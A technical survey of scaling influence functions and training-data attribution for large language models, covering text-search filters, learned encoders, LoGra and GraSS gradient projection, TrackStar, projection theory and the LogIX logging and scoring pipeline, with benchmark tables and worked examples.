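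The filter doesn't exclude every thematic match. When Grosse and colleagues ran the shutdown query on filtered data, the top sequence for the largest model was a monologue by a chronically ill person whose body parts argue with one another. It contains "shut", "down" and "living", though the first two come from "shut up" and "lay back down". A query this long matches a lot of text by accident, and some of that text is relevant. This is less likely with a short factual query.

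Filtering also makes queries harder to compare. If two queries produce different lists of influential sequences, the model may have learned the two answers from different data, or the text search may have returned different candidates. Grosse and colleagues give this as one of the filter's main drawbacks. One remedy would be to pool all the queries' candidates and score every query against the whole pool in a shared pass. This would need no additional training gradients, but it would still miss sequences that share few words with any of the queries.

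The filter also lets through many sequences with little influence, partly because it ignores word order. Grosse and colleagues found that a sequence had a strong influence only if the phrase related to the prompt came before the phrase related to the completion. For a query about the first President, the filter gives the same score to "George Washington was the first President of the United States" and to the sentence with its halves swapped, but the first version should have much less influence. For an English-to-Mandarin translation query, one training sequence with English sentences followed by their translations had an influence of 0.116, which fell to 0.030 when the researchers reversed the order. These false matches waste some gradient computations but do no other harm, since their influence scores rank them low.

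A lexical filter is likely to find the source of a copied answer, because even a heavily reworded copy should share many tokens with the original. Grosse and colleagues searched filtered data for the sources of many of the assistant's answers. Apart from famous quotations, they found no clear case of a copied sentence or of a paragraph that followed another's sequence of ideas. To check that influence scores can detect copying, they also searched unfiltered data with six queries that complete well-known passages, such as the Gettysburg Address. The top-ranked sequences contained those passages.

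### How large a random sample matches the filter

To decide whether they could do without the filter, Grosse and colleagues estimated how many unfiltered sequences they would have to scan to find ten with scores at least as high as the filter's ten best. They used the power laws that they had fitted to the top 500 scores, or top 0.01%, from scans of 5 million sequences. Under such a law, the share of sequences that score above $x$ is

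$$P(\text{score}>x)=10^{-4}\,(x/x_{\min})^{-a},$$

where $x_{\min}$ is the score at which the top 0.01% begins and $a$ sets how quickly high scores become rare. If $x_{10}$ is the tenth-best score among the filtered candidates, the number of sequences $N$ that should contain ten scores at that level satisfies $N\cdot P(\text{score}>x_{10})=10$, so

$$N=100{,}000\,(x_{10}/x_{\min})^{a}.$$

The number of sequences needed to match the filter varied considerably between queries, but about 5 million were enough for most of them. The filter used 10,000 gradients, about 500 times fewer.

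For a query that needs 5 million sequences, the estimate involves little extrapolation because the scan covered that many. About ten of the scanned sequences should already score above $x_{10}$, and one could count them directly. With 500 scores in the tail, the standard error of $a$ is about 4.5% of its value, which gives an error of roughly 20% in $N$. The estimate is less reliable for a query that needs far more than 5 million sequences. At 500 million, the same uncertainty in $a$ gives an error of nearly 50%, and no scanned sequence scores high enough to check whether the power law still holds that far into the tail.

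Grosse and colleagues tested the fit with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. A p-value of 0.1 or less is usually considered evidence against the power law. Two of the eight queries had p-values of 0.01, including the simple factual query that completes "Water is composed of", and a third had 0.10. The estimate depends on the top ten scores, but a good result on this test is only weak evidence that the power law fits them, because the largest gap usually lies among the hundreds of scores lower in the tail.

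The criterion also counts influential sequences regardless of which ones they are. A 1% sample of a corpus has a 1% chance of containing any particular document. It may well contain ten other sequences that are just as influential, which is enough for studying a general behaviour such as resistance to shutdown, but not for finding the source of a specific claim.

We can use the same numbers to estimate roughly how much the filter misses. Suppose it searches a corpus of 500 million sequences, or about 256 billion tokens. If a random 5 million of them contain ten sequences at least as influential as the filter's tenth-best result, the whole corpus contains about a thousand. The filter would quickly find ten of these highly influential sequences but miss about 99% of them.

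### BM25 against influence scores on 365 million passages

Chang and colleagues compared text search and influence scores over all of English C4, the collection of web passages used to pretrain their 8-billion-parameter model. They wrote 5,415 factual queries, such as one asking which country Carleton College is in, and used the correct answers as the completions. For each query, they retrieved the top ten passages with each of three methods: BM25, Gecko (a text-embedding model that matches passages by meaning) and TrackStar, their own influence method.

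They measured whether the retrieved passages state the fact and whether those passages affect the model. A separate language model judged whether each passage supports the fact. A manual check of 200 judgements found that 13% of the passages it marked as supporting did not support the fact, while 11% of the others did. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages one divided by the position of the first supporting passage, so it equals 1 if that passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Recall@10 is the share of queries with at least one supporting passage in the top ten. To measure the effect on the model, they used the tail-patch score, which comes from one extra training step on each retrieved passage.

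| Method | MRR | Recall@10 | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.845 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 0.826 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11% |

BM25 is much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raise the answer's probability about two and a half times as much. Gecko finds supporting passages almost as often as BM25, but its passages affect the model even less than BM25's. Matching by meaning therefore doesn't bring the results closer to an influence ranking, at least for these queries.

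In a smaller experiment with 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, Chang and colleagues knew which sentences stated each fact. Training on those sentences gave a tail-patch score of +0.52%, compared with +0.41% for BM25's choices and +0.90% for TrackStar's. Even perfect retrieval of the fact would have fallen well short of TrackStar, so the difference does not arise because BM25 picks poor examples. Some of the gap may arise because the tail-patch test resembles TrackStar's own calculation, but the results show that a sentence can state a fact without being among those that would most increase the model's confidence in it.

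Many of TrackStar's passages still share words with the query. For facts that appear between 100 and 1,000 times in C4, close to 40% of its passages state the fact, and a further 40% contain at least part of one of the two names involved. For a query about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage is about a different Alemayehu, and the model may have used the first name to predict an Ethiopian city. A text search could find that passage because the name is rare. It would be less likely to find the top passage for "Disneyland is named after", which says that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. This passage shares only the common words "is named after" with the query, so thousands of other passages probably score higher.

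These results show that BM25's top ten cannot replace an influence ranking, but how well BM25 would work as a filter is still unknown, because Chang and colleagues scored every passage and never tested the two steps together. A filter only has to include the influential passages in its top 10,000, which the influence scores then sort. In a corpus of 365 million passages, however, that means keeping only about one in 36,500. One could measure what such a filter loses by counting how many passages in TrackStar's top ten fall outside BM25's top 10,000.

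A filter can also make an influence method look better than it is. Earlier work on tracing facts had included only about 300 unrelated sentences among the candidates for each query. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, an older gradient-based method, its MRR was 0.401 in that setting but 0.001 on all 19.6 million sentences. Among millions of candidates, a noisy method gives some irrelevant sentences very high scores, and filtering removes most of them from the results. This may be useful in practice, but the relevance of a filtered top-ten list is partly due to the text search and shouldn't count as evidence that the influence scores are accurate.

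### Nearest neighbours in the model's own representations

A filter can also use the model being studied. In *FastIF*, Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) ran each training example through the model, took the final internal representation (the list of numbers from which the model makes its prediction), and kept the examples whose representations were closest to the query's. This requires a forward pass for every training example but no backward pass, and the stored representations can be reused for all later queries.

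Their model was a version of BERT with 14.7 million trainable parameters, fine-tuned on about 390,000 sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. Since they could compute influence scores for the whole training set, they could measure directly what the filter lost:

| Neighbours kept | Share of the most influential examples kept | Share kept by random selection |
|---|---|---|
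| 50,000 | about 60% | about 15% |
| 5,000 | about 20% | about 1.5% |

The filter is clearly better than chance, but it loses about 40% of the most influential examples even when it keeps more than a tenth of the training set. The fastest configuration kept only 1,000 neighbours, so it can have retained at most about 20% of those examples. With a faster preconditioning step and four GPUs, this configuration reduced the time per query from more than two hours to about a minute and a half.

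Guo and colleagues also report a correlation of more than 0.99 between the fast and the full influence scores. The fast method doesn't score the examples it discards, so this figure can cover only those it kept. It shows that the faster preconditioning was accurate, but it doesn't measure the filter's recall. More encouragingly, removing up to 100 of the top examples and retraining changed the loss about as much when the fast method chose the examples as when the full method did. The filter apparently replaced many of the missing examples with others that had a similar effect. As with the random sample of pretraining data, the results may be good enough for studying a behaviour even when the list of individual examples is far from complete.

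### Encoders trained to predict influence

Text search and representation distance both use similarity as a stand-in for influence. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) instead trains a small text encoder to predict the influence ranking. The encoder turns each text into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and the similarity between the embeddings of a query and a training example serves as the predicted influence. Once the encoder is trained, the large model no longer has to process the example.

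The encoder's training labels are cosine similarities between the large model's gradients. Kachler and colleagues computed gradients for 3,000 training examples and 1,500 queries, so 4,500 gradients gave 4.5 million pairs. They used only the gradients for the weights of LoRA adapters, small matrices added to a model so that fine-tuning takes less compute. The encoder learned to reproduce the similarities, and part of its training loss gave extra weight to the highest-ranked examples for each query. The similarity calculation doesn't include a curvature matrix, so the encoder learns a simpler quantity than the influence score defined by EK-FAC.

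An encoder with 68 million parameters processed examples 35 times faster than a method that computes compressed gradients on the 4-billion-parameter target model. Kachler and colleagues also tested larger encoders on two retrieval tasks, using a 1-billion-parameter target model. The first task was to find 66 toxic examples among about 10,000 conversations. For this task, the table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.007 for a random one. The second was to search 5,473 candidates for the training examples that state a given fact, and the table gives the recall in the top 50.

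| Method | Toxic examples | Stated facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.292 | 0.349 |
| Encoder before training on influence | 0.544 | 0.279 |
| Influcoder | 0.646 | 0.460 |
| LESS (compares LoRA gradients directly) | 0.659 | 0.499 |

Influcoder comes close to the gradient method on both tasks. On the toxicity task, it took about two minutes to score the examples, plus four minutes of setup, while LESS took 80 minutes. BM25 does poorly at finding toxic examples, probably because they are more alike in general character than in the words they use.

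However, the encoder works well only on the kind of text it was trained on. Kachler and colleagues trained one on instructions and answers, where its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with the gradient-based ranking. On FineWeb, a collection of web pages, the correlation fell to 0.06. Anyone filtering a pretraining corpus this way would have to train the encoder on samples from that corpus, and those samples might still miss rare kinds of documents.

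The correlation of 0.60 is also hard to translate into a filter's recall. It uses each example's average influence over all the queries, and averaging removes much of the noise in individual scores. A filter has to rank examples for one query at a time, which is probably harder.

The small embeddings would be practical for a large corpus. The smallest encoder produces 512 numbers per text, so embeddings for 365 million passages would take about 370 gigabytes in half precision, and standard nearest-neighbour software could search them quickly. Kachler and colleagues leave this search to future work. Their largest test pool had only about 10,000 examples, whereas a filter for pretraining data would have to find 10,000 sequences among hundreds of millions.

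## Projecting training gradients during the backward pass

A program can store training gradients for later queries only if it first shrinks each one from billions of numbers to thousands. The usual way is projection. The program multiplies every training gradient by the same fixed matrix $R$, which has one column per weight and far fewer rows, and keeps the short vector that results. It projects the query gradient and the curvature matrix as well, then computes the influence score in the smaller space:

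$$s(z)\approx (Rg_q)^{\top}\,(RGR^{\top}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,(Rg_z)$$

The projected curvature matrix is small enough to invert directly, but the projection matrix $R$ is too large to use easily. Choe and colleagues estimate that $R$ would take up 128 terabytes for a model with 8 billion weights and a projection to about 4,000 dimensions. Multiplying one gradient by $R$ would take about 33 trillion multiplications, more than two and a half times as many as the forward and backward passes need to compute the gradient of a 512-token sequence.

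### Two earlier workarounds

*TRAK*, which uses a random matrix, met this limit with a much smaller model. For 300 million weights and 1,024 dimensions, the matrix would take up more than a terabyte, so the software never stores it. A custom GPU program generates each entry as it is needed for the multiplication, then discards it. The entries come from a pseudo-random sequence, so the program can regenerate the same matrix for the next gradient. On the hardware tested, this was more than 200 times faster than generating the matrix in blocks, but the program still needs the complete gradient as its input.

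*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) projects gradients onto the eigenvectors of the Hessian with the largest eigenvalues, without building the full gradient. It finds these eigenvectors with Arnoldi iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian, builds a set of perpendicular directions from the results, and extracts the leading eigenvectors from a small matrix. Each number in the projected gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weights move along one eigenvector. Forward-mode differentiation computes this rate directly during a forward pass.

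This worked for models of up to 300 million parameters. But it needs a separate calculation for each dimension, and each eigenvector is as large as the model, so storing 4,000 of them would again take 128 terabytes. Choe and colleagues report that both methods ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU with models of more than a billion parameters.

### Projecting from both sides

LoGra, the method that Choe and colleagues introduced, avoids both the large matrix and the complete gradient. It works directly on the outer products that make up a linear layer's gradient. As before, $a_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$ and $g_t$ is the gradient at its output. LoGra uses two small matrices for each layer: $R_{\text{in}}$, which shortens the inputs to $k$ numbers, and $R_{\text{out}}$, which shortens the output gradients to $k$ numbers. Applying them to the two sides of the gradient gives

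$$R_{\text{out}}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\,a_t^{\top}\Big)R_{\text{in}}^{\top}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R_{\text{out}}\,g_t\big)\big(R_{\text{in}}\,a_t\big)^{\top}.$$

The left side builds the full gradient and then shrinks it, while the right side shrinks the two vectors for each token as they appear in the forward and backward passes, then adds up small $k\times k$ matrices. Both give the same $k^2$ numbers, so the rearrangement doesn't reduce accuracy. All the error comes from the directions that $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ leave out.

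Query batching uses almost the same identity, but with thin matrices taken from one particular query. Here they are the same for every query.

As an example, take a layer with four inputs and four outputs, a sequence of two tokens, and $k=2$:

$$a_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\2\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad g_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\\0\\2\end{pmatrix},\quad a_2=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad g_2=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

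$$R_{\text{in}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&-1\\1&-1&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R_{\text{out}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The inputs shrink to $(2,4)$ and $(2,0)$, and the output gradients to $(2,0)$ and $(1,3)$. The projected gradient is therefore

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&4\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}6&8\\6&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

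Building the full 4 × 4 gradient and multiplying it by $R_{\text{out}}$ on the left and $R_{\text{in}}^{\top}$ on the right gives the same four numbers. (The example leaves out the constant that usually rescales a random projection.)

The saving is much larger in a real layer. The table compares the two methods in full precision for a 4,096 × 16,384 feed-forward matrix and a sequence of 512 tokens, with 4,096 stored numbers ($k=64$).

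| | Ordinary projection | Two-sided projection |
|---|---|---|
| Projection matrices | 1.1 TB | 5.2 MB |
| Gradient built for each sequence | 268 MB | 16 KB |
| Extra multiplications | 309 billion | 0.67 billion |

The last row counts only the multiplications added to the 69 billion already needed for the forward pass and the backward pass to the layer's inputs. Two-sided projection adds about 1%. For a whole model with 8 billion weights, Choe and colleagues estimate that the projection matrices take about 1 gigabyte instead of 128 terabytes. For a square layer with $n$ weights and $D$ stored numbers, the matrices shrink from $nD$ entries to $2\sqrt{nD}$.

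The idea is older than LoGra. Chang and colleagues, who use it in TrackStar, credit it to a 2020 paper on gradient-based attribution by Garima Pruthi and colleagues. It is also useful for more than ranking single sequences. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) uses LoGra for Llama 3.1 8B because its algorithm builds a group of training examples step by step and needs many inner products with stored gradients at each step.

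### Adding small layers to the model

An engineer can implement two-sided projection without writing any new differentiation code. LoGra attaches a side branch of three small linear layers to each layer of the model. The first has the weights $R_{\text{in}}$, the middle one is a $k\times k$ matrix $B$ that starts at zero, and the last has the weights $R_{\text{out}}^{\top}$. If $W$ is the layer's original weight matrix, its output becomes

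$$W a_t+R_{\text{out}}^{\top}\,B\,R_{\text{in}}\,a_t.$$

Because $B$ is zero, the branch adds nothing to the output. It doesn't change the gradients that flow back to earlier layers either. But the loss still has a gradient with respect to $B$. Changing $B$ by a small amount $\Delta$ changes the loss by

$$\sum_t g_t^{\top}R_{\text{out}}^{\top}\,\Delta\,R_{\text{in}}\,a_t,$$

so the gradient for $B$ is $\sum_t(R_{\text{out}}g_t)(R_{\text{in}}a_t)^{\top}$, which is exactly the projected gradient. The engineer only has to ask the usual software for the gradient of $B$, separately for each sequence. In LogIX, the library that Choe and colleagues released with the paper, one function call adds the branches.

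The design resembles a LoRA adapter with an added middle layer, except that the branch is not trained. Apart from how damping enters, the projected score is the influence function of a model that can change only through its $B$ matrices. If a training sequence mainly moved the weights in directions that these matrices cannot reproduce, its score will be too low.

### Random directions or principal components

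The simplest choice is to fill $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ with random numbers from a normal distribution, which needs no data and treats all directions alike. With suitable scaling, this preserves the inner product of two gradients on average, though any single inner product has some error.

Damping already gives little weight to directions with small curvature eigenvalues, so a projection that keeps the directions with large eigenvalues should lose less than one that ignores eigenvalues. Choe and colleagues approximate these high-curvature directions with K-FAC, which describes a layer's curvature using two covariance matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. They set $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ to the leading eigenvectors of these matrices, which amounts to a principal component analysis (PCA) of the inputs and of the output gradients.

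In their retraining tests, PCA was more accurate than random projection on two small image classifiers but less accurate on GPT-2 with the WikiText dataset. They suspect the cause is their version of K-FAC, which is based on the formula for a simple network that uses each weight once per example, whereas a transformer applies the same weights at every token. The leading eigenvectors of the two covariance matrices may therefore miss the largest components of GPT-2's curvature. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and they used random projection for their larger models.

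Choosing the directions for each side separately can also drop directions that matter far more than some it keeps, even if K-FAC is exact. Suppose that the eigenvalues on both sides fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and that $k=64$. The projection keeps the combination of the two 64th eigenvectors, whose eigenvalue is 1/4,096, but drops the combination of the first and the 65th, whose eigenvalue is 1/65, about 63 times as large.

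Other evidence supports choosing directions from the curvature. On a small image classifier, Schioppa and colleagues found that a random projection needed considerably more dimensions than Arnoldi iteration to recover the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian. Heo and colleagues have since returned to a PCA-like basis for one-bit compression on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so the poor result on GPT-2 was probably due more to that implementation than to the idea.

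### Sparse projection

*GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) replaces the dense random projection with a sparse one, which leaves out most of the multiplications. Each entry of the gradient contributes to a single output, with a random sign, instead of to every output. The amount of computation therefore no longer depends on the number of outputs, and entries that are zero require none.

Another way to compress a gradient is to apply a mask, which keeps some entries and ignores the rest. The entries can be chosen at random (a random mask) or learned to best preserve the dot products between gradients (a selective mask). GraSS applies a mask first and then a sparse projection to the remaining entries.

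Simply replacing LoGra's two dense matrices with sparse ones makes the program slower. With only 64 outputs on each side, many GPU threads try to write to the same few places and get in one another's way. Using 256 outputs on each side would ease the congestion, but it would produce 65,536 numbers per layer, and the layer's projected curvature matrix would have 4.3 billion entries. The factorised version, FactGraSS, gets around this in three steps, shown here for 4,096 stored numbers:

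1. Keep 128 of the layer's inputs and 128 of its output gradients, at the same positions for every token and every sequence.
2. Multiply the two shortened vectors for each token and add up the results. This gives a 128 × 128 sample of the entries of the true gradient.
3. Apply a sparse projection that reduces these 16,384 entries to 4,096.

For the 4,096 × 16,384 matrix above, FactGraSS would use only one in every 4,096 gradient entries. It is surprising that this works. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText and measured the LDS with three different numbers of stored dimensions per layer. The last column gives the compression time for the largest number of dimensions.

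| Method | LDS at 256 | LDS at 1,024 | LDS at 4,096 | Time at 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra (dense, random) | 0.119 | 0.182 | 0.234 | 22.2 s |
| Sparse matrices on both sides | 0.124 | 0.190 | 0.239 | 136.5 s |
| Random mask only | 0.103 | 0.148 | 0.239 | 5.6 s |
| FactGraSS, random mask | 0.113 | 0.178 | 0.236 | 6.3 s |
| FactGraSS, selective mask | 0.110 | 0.186 | 0.238 | 6.3 s |

The number of dimensions affects the LDS much more than the method does. Going from 256 to 4,096 dimensions roughly doubles the LDS for every method, while at 4,096 the five methods' scores lie within 0.006 of one another. At that size, even a random mask that keeps only 64 inputs and 64 output gradients does as well as a dense projection. Hu and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. The mask falls behind at 1,024 dimensions, so it seems safe only when the number of dimensions is large.

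On Llama 3.1 8B, FactGraSS compressed gradients more than two and a half times as fast as LoGra, but computing and saving the gradients became only about 17% faster overall because the forward and backward passes take most of the time. The evidence for its accuracy at this scale is limited to examples that the researchers picked as the most relevant of the top ten, after filtering out outliers. There is little reason to accept an unknown loss of accuracy for a 17% speedup.

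An alternative to projection is to select whole components of the model and use only their gradients. *Select or Project?* (2026) reports that, for certain tasks, a well-chosen subset of components gives more accurate results than either a random projection or the full gradient, and takes less compute than projecting. A subset can beat the full gradient only on a test that measures something other than agreement with the full gradient's scores. The result is therefore about which parts of the model are informative for a task, and provides little evidence of how faithfully a projection reproduces the influence formula.

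### TrackStar's sixteen blocks

Chang and colleagues had to store a gradient for each of 365 million passages, so they did not have room for thousands of numbers per layer. They divided the 32 layers of their 8-billion-parameter model into eight groups of four consecutive layers and treated the attention and feed-forward weights separately, which made 16 blocks. They joined the gradient matrices in each block into one matrix and projected it from both sides to a 64 × 64 matrix. Each passage's gradient therefore took 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, about one for every 120,000 weights.

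Projecting a joined matrix gives the same result as projecting each piece separately and adding the projections. The layers in a block therefore share the same 4,096 numbers, and their contributions cannot be told apart. LoGra keeps the layers separate, storing 64 × 64 numbers for each of the 96 feed-forward matrices in Llama 3 8B. That comes to about 393,000 numbers per sequence, six times as many as TrackStar stores, even without the attention layers.

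Before projecting, TrackStar divides each entry of the gradient by its typical size, which the optimiser recorded during training. This reduces the effect of a few weights with unusually large gradients. After entry-by-entry division, a token's gradient would normally no longer be an outer product of two vectors, as happens in EK-FAC. But the optimiser here is Adafactor, which normally stores the typical sizes for a weight matrix as one number per row and one per column. The division then only rescales rows and columns, so the program could apply it directly to each token's two vectors.

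The blocks also keep the curvature matrices small. TrackStar estimates curvature from the products of projected gradients, averaged over many examples. A single matrix for all 65,536 dimensions would have 4.3 billion entries. TrackStar ignores the interactions between blocks, so it needs only 16 matrices of 4,096 × 4,096, with a total of 268 million entries. Inverting them takes about 256 times less computation than inverting the single matrix. TrackStar multiplies both the training and the query gradients by the inverse square root of these matrices, so that the score becomes an ordinary dot product.

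The curvature matrices are applied after projection, so researchers can change them without recomputing the training gradients. Chang and colleagues adapt the matrices to a task by mixing in a second matrix estimated from the queries. This reduces the weight of roughly the 1,000 strongest components that the queries have in common, such as those produced by a shared question template. In their test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the change raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.295 to 0.365, but the tail-patch score only from 0.87% to 0.90%.

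### How many dimensions are enough

*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which papers often use to justify projection, is not enough to justify it for influence functions. The lemma guarantees that a random projection to a modest number of dimensions roughly preserves the distances between a fixed set of vectors. But an influence score also contains the inverse of the curvature matrix, and projection changes the matrix that the program inverts.

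Without damping, they prove that a projection preserves the scores of all gradients within the span of the curvature matrix only if it has at least as many dimensions as the matrix has non-zero eigenvalues. For a large model, this is typically about the number of training examples, so a million sequences would need a million dimensions. Damping reduces the requirement to a multiple of the effective dimension,

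$$d_\lambda=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda},$$

which counts each direction by the weight that damping leaves it. For example, suppose that a curvature matrix has 10 eigenvalues of 100, 100 eigenvalues of 1 and 10,000 eigenvalues of 0.01. With $\lambda=1$, its effective dimension is about 159, although it has 10,110 non-zero eigenvalues.

Two-sided projection is efficient, but halving its guaranteed error takes sixteen times as many dimensions, compared with four times for an ordinary random projection, because each side has to reach the required accuracy on its own. New queries add another error because part of a query's gradient usually lies outside the span of the training gradients. This part has no effect on the exact score, but projection mixes it with the rest of the gradient, so some of it affects the projected score. This error shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

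Hu and colleagues checked the theory on three small image models with 5,000 training examples each. The error began to fall once the number of dimensions reached roughly the effective dimension, and 10 to 100 times that number gave nearly the best LDS. Stronger damping made the projected scores match the exact ones more closely, but the LDS was usually highest at an intermediate setting because strong damping also removes useful curvature information. They therefore recommend choosing the damping first, using a large projection and a small validation set, and then the number of dimensions. The theory does not yet cover EK-FAC, and they did not test a language model.

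### Retraining tests and the 8-billion-parameter model

Choe and colleagues compared LoGra with EK-FAC by retraining three small models: a three-layer network and a ResNet-9 for classifying images, and GPT-2 on WikiText. For the LDS, they drew 100 random halves of each training set and retrained the model 5 to 20 times on each half. They also removed the examples that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured how many test images it misclassified or how much worse it predicted test passages.

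LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC and noticeably better than the other methods, which included plain gradient dot products and, on images, TRAK. The gap with EK-FAC may be small because LoGra avoids one of EK-FAC's approximations. LoGra's projected curvature matrix is small enough to compute in full for each layer, so the matrix is more accurate within the directions that LoGra keeps.

These tests used 128 × 128 numbers per layer, while the runs on billion-parameter models used 64 × 64 and only the feed-forward layers. A feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 has 2.4 million entries, so the tests kept one number for every 144 entries. In Llama 3 8B, it has 59 million, and the projection kept one for every 14,336. Compression was therefore about a hundred times stronger on the larger model, where nobody could check the results by retraining. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) later went further, keeping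 32 × 32 numbers per layer before applying the additional compression of Li and colleagues. In the GPT-2 results above, LoGra's LDS was 0.182 at 32 × 32, compared with 0.234 at 64 × 64.

The number of dimensions a projection needs should depend on the effective dimension rather than the size of the matrix, so a hundredfold increase in compression need not cause a large loss. The most direct evidence comes from Chang and colleagues, who varied the number of dimensions in TrackStar for models of three sizes. The mean reciprocal rank and the tail-patch score both began to level off at around 65,536 dimensions for the models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, but were still rising at that point for the 8-billion-parameter model.

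TrackStar's published results for that model therefore probably understate how well the method could do with more storage. The gap may be smaller for other kinds of query, since Chang and colleagues expect facts about many people and places to be especially hard to compress. They stopped at 65,536 dimensions because the index already took up 87 terabytes, and doubling the dimensions would have doubled its size.

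## Logging gradients to disk and scoring queries from the stored index

An attribution system with a stored index works in two phases. The logging phase runs every training sequence through the model once and saves its projected gradient. The scoring phase computes the gradients of new queries and compares them with the saved ones. The LogIX library by Choe and colleagues carries out both. They measured it on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, with one billion tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. (Meta has not published Llama 3's training data, so they could only suppose that it includes most of these pages.)

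### A training batch in the logging phase

LogIX uses hooks, which are functions that the PyTorch framework calls whenever a chosen layer runs. A researcher can therefore keep an existing training script and wrap a few lines of it. With 64 × 64 projection, each batch goes through four steps:

1. During the forward and backward passes, the hooks catch the inputs and the output gradients of each feed-forward matrix.
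2. LoGra's two-sided projection shortens both to 64 numbers per token and combines them into one block of 4,096 numbers for each sequence and matrix.
3. The program multiplies every pair of these 4,096 numbers and adds the products to a running total. Averaged over all sequences, the total becomes the projected curvature matrix.
4. A separate process writes the projected gradients to disk, with an identifier for each sequence, while the GPU starts on the next batch.

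The script leaves out the optimiser step, so all the gradients are computed with the same weights. It also has to sum the loss over tokens, because averaging it over the batch would make the size of a sequence's gradient depend on the lengths of the other sequences in its batch.

The gradients can easily be written to disk while the computation runs. A batch of 16 sequences of 512 tokens takes about 1.7 seconds and produces 25 megabytes in full precision, so the disk only needs to write about 15 megabytes per second. The curvature totals are harder to accommodate because they take 6.4 gigabytes of GPU memory. LogIX can instead keep them in CPU memory, moving each one to the GPU when the computation reaches its layer and back afterwards. This may slow logging if the connection between CPU and GPU is slow.

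Combining the tokens in step 2 saves space for sequences longer than 32 tokens. For a 512-token sequence, the sum takes 4,096 numbers per matrix, while keeping the short vectors for every token would take 65,536. But the sum doesn't show which part of the sequence was influential. The Bergson library can store a gradient for every token, as Quirke and colleagues describe, but this makes the index hundreds of times larger for 512-token sequences.

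At LogIX's fastest measured speed, logging a billion tokens takes 59 hours on one GPU, so an interruption can waste a lot of work. dattri-LLM, a library by Liu and colleagues, writes each gradient before adding the index entry that points to it, so everything up to the last entry is still readable after a crash. It also identifies each sequence by a hash of its content, so the gradients still match their texts if someone shuffles the dataset.

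### A batch of queries in the scoring phase

The scoring program computes the query gradients with the same hooks and projection matrices used for the stored gradients. It then preconditions the query gradients once per query with the inverse of the damped curvature matrices, leaving the stored gradients unchanged. Choe and colleagues set the damping for each layer to a tenth of that layer's average eigenvalue.

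Next, the program reads the index in blocks. A block of 256 training gradients takes up about 0.4 gigabytes. The program multiplies it by a matrix of 256 query gradients to get 65,536 influence scores in a single operation, then discards the block and loads the next one.

The complete table of scores for 256 queries and two million sequences takes only 2 gigabytes, which is small enough to keep. For the 5,415 queries and 365 million passages that Chang and colleagues used, the table would take about 8 terabytes. At that size, keeping only a running list of the best results for each query is more practical.

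The index is usually much larger than the computer's memory, so the speed of reading it from disk matters. LogIX uses memory-mapped files, which let a program treat a file on disk as an ordinary array. The operating system loads each part when the program reaches it, without the extra copy that a normal read makes from the system's memory to the program's. This works best when the program reads the file from beginning to end, as a full scan does.

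LogIX also loads the next block while the GPU multiplies the current one by the query gradients. Each block then takes about as long as the slower of the two operations. Multiplying is much faster than reading, so a larger batch of queries adds little to the total time.

### Measurements on one GPU

Choe and colleagues compared LoGra with EK-FAC on one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. EK-FAC stored only its curvature factors and recomputed training gradients for every batch of queries.

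| | EK-FAC | LoGra, small batches | LoGra, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Logging** | | | |
| Sequences per batch | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Tokens per second | 1,740, then 419 | 3,430 | 4,696 |
| GPU memory | 71 GB, then 80 GB | 23 GB | 79 GB |
| Disk space | 89 GB | 3.5 TB | 3.5 TB |
| **Scoring** | | | |
| Training sequences × queries per batch | 4 × 4 | 256 × 4 | 256 × 256 |
| Pairs per second | 12.2 | 1,599.6 | 79,003.9 |
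| GPU memory | 75 GB | 14 GB | 15 GB |

EK-FAC has two logging speeds because it needs two passes, one to fit the eigenvectors and one to correct the eigenvalues. For LoGra, larger batches make logging only 37% faster but use more than three times as much memory, so logging on a GPU with less memory would be only a little slower.

The number of queries matters far more in the scoring phase. Dividing the pairs per second by the number of queries shows that the program moves through the index at 400 training sequences per second with four queries and 309 with 256. A complete scan takes about 81 minutes for four queries and 105 minutes for 256. Scoring 64 times as many queries takes only 30% longer because most of the time goes into reading the index. The overlap between reading and computation isn't perfect, or the scan would have taken the same time in both cases.

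This also makes a stored index slow for single queries. On this hardware, one query would still take more than an hour, whereas a batch of 256 averages about 25 seconds per query.

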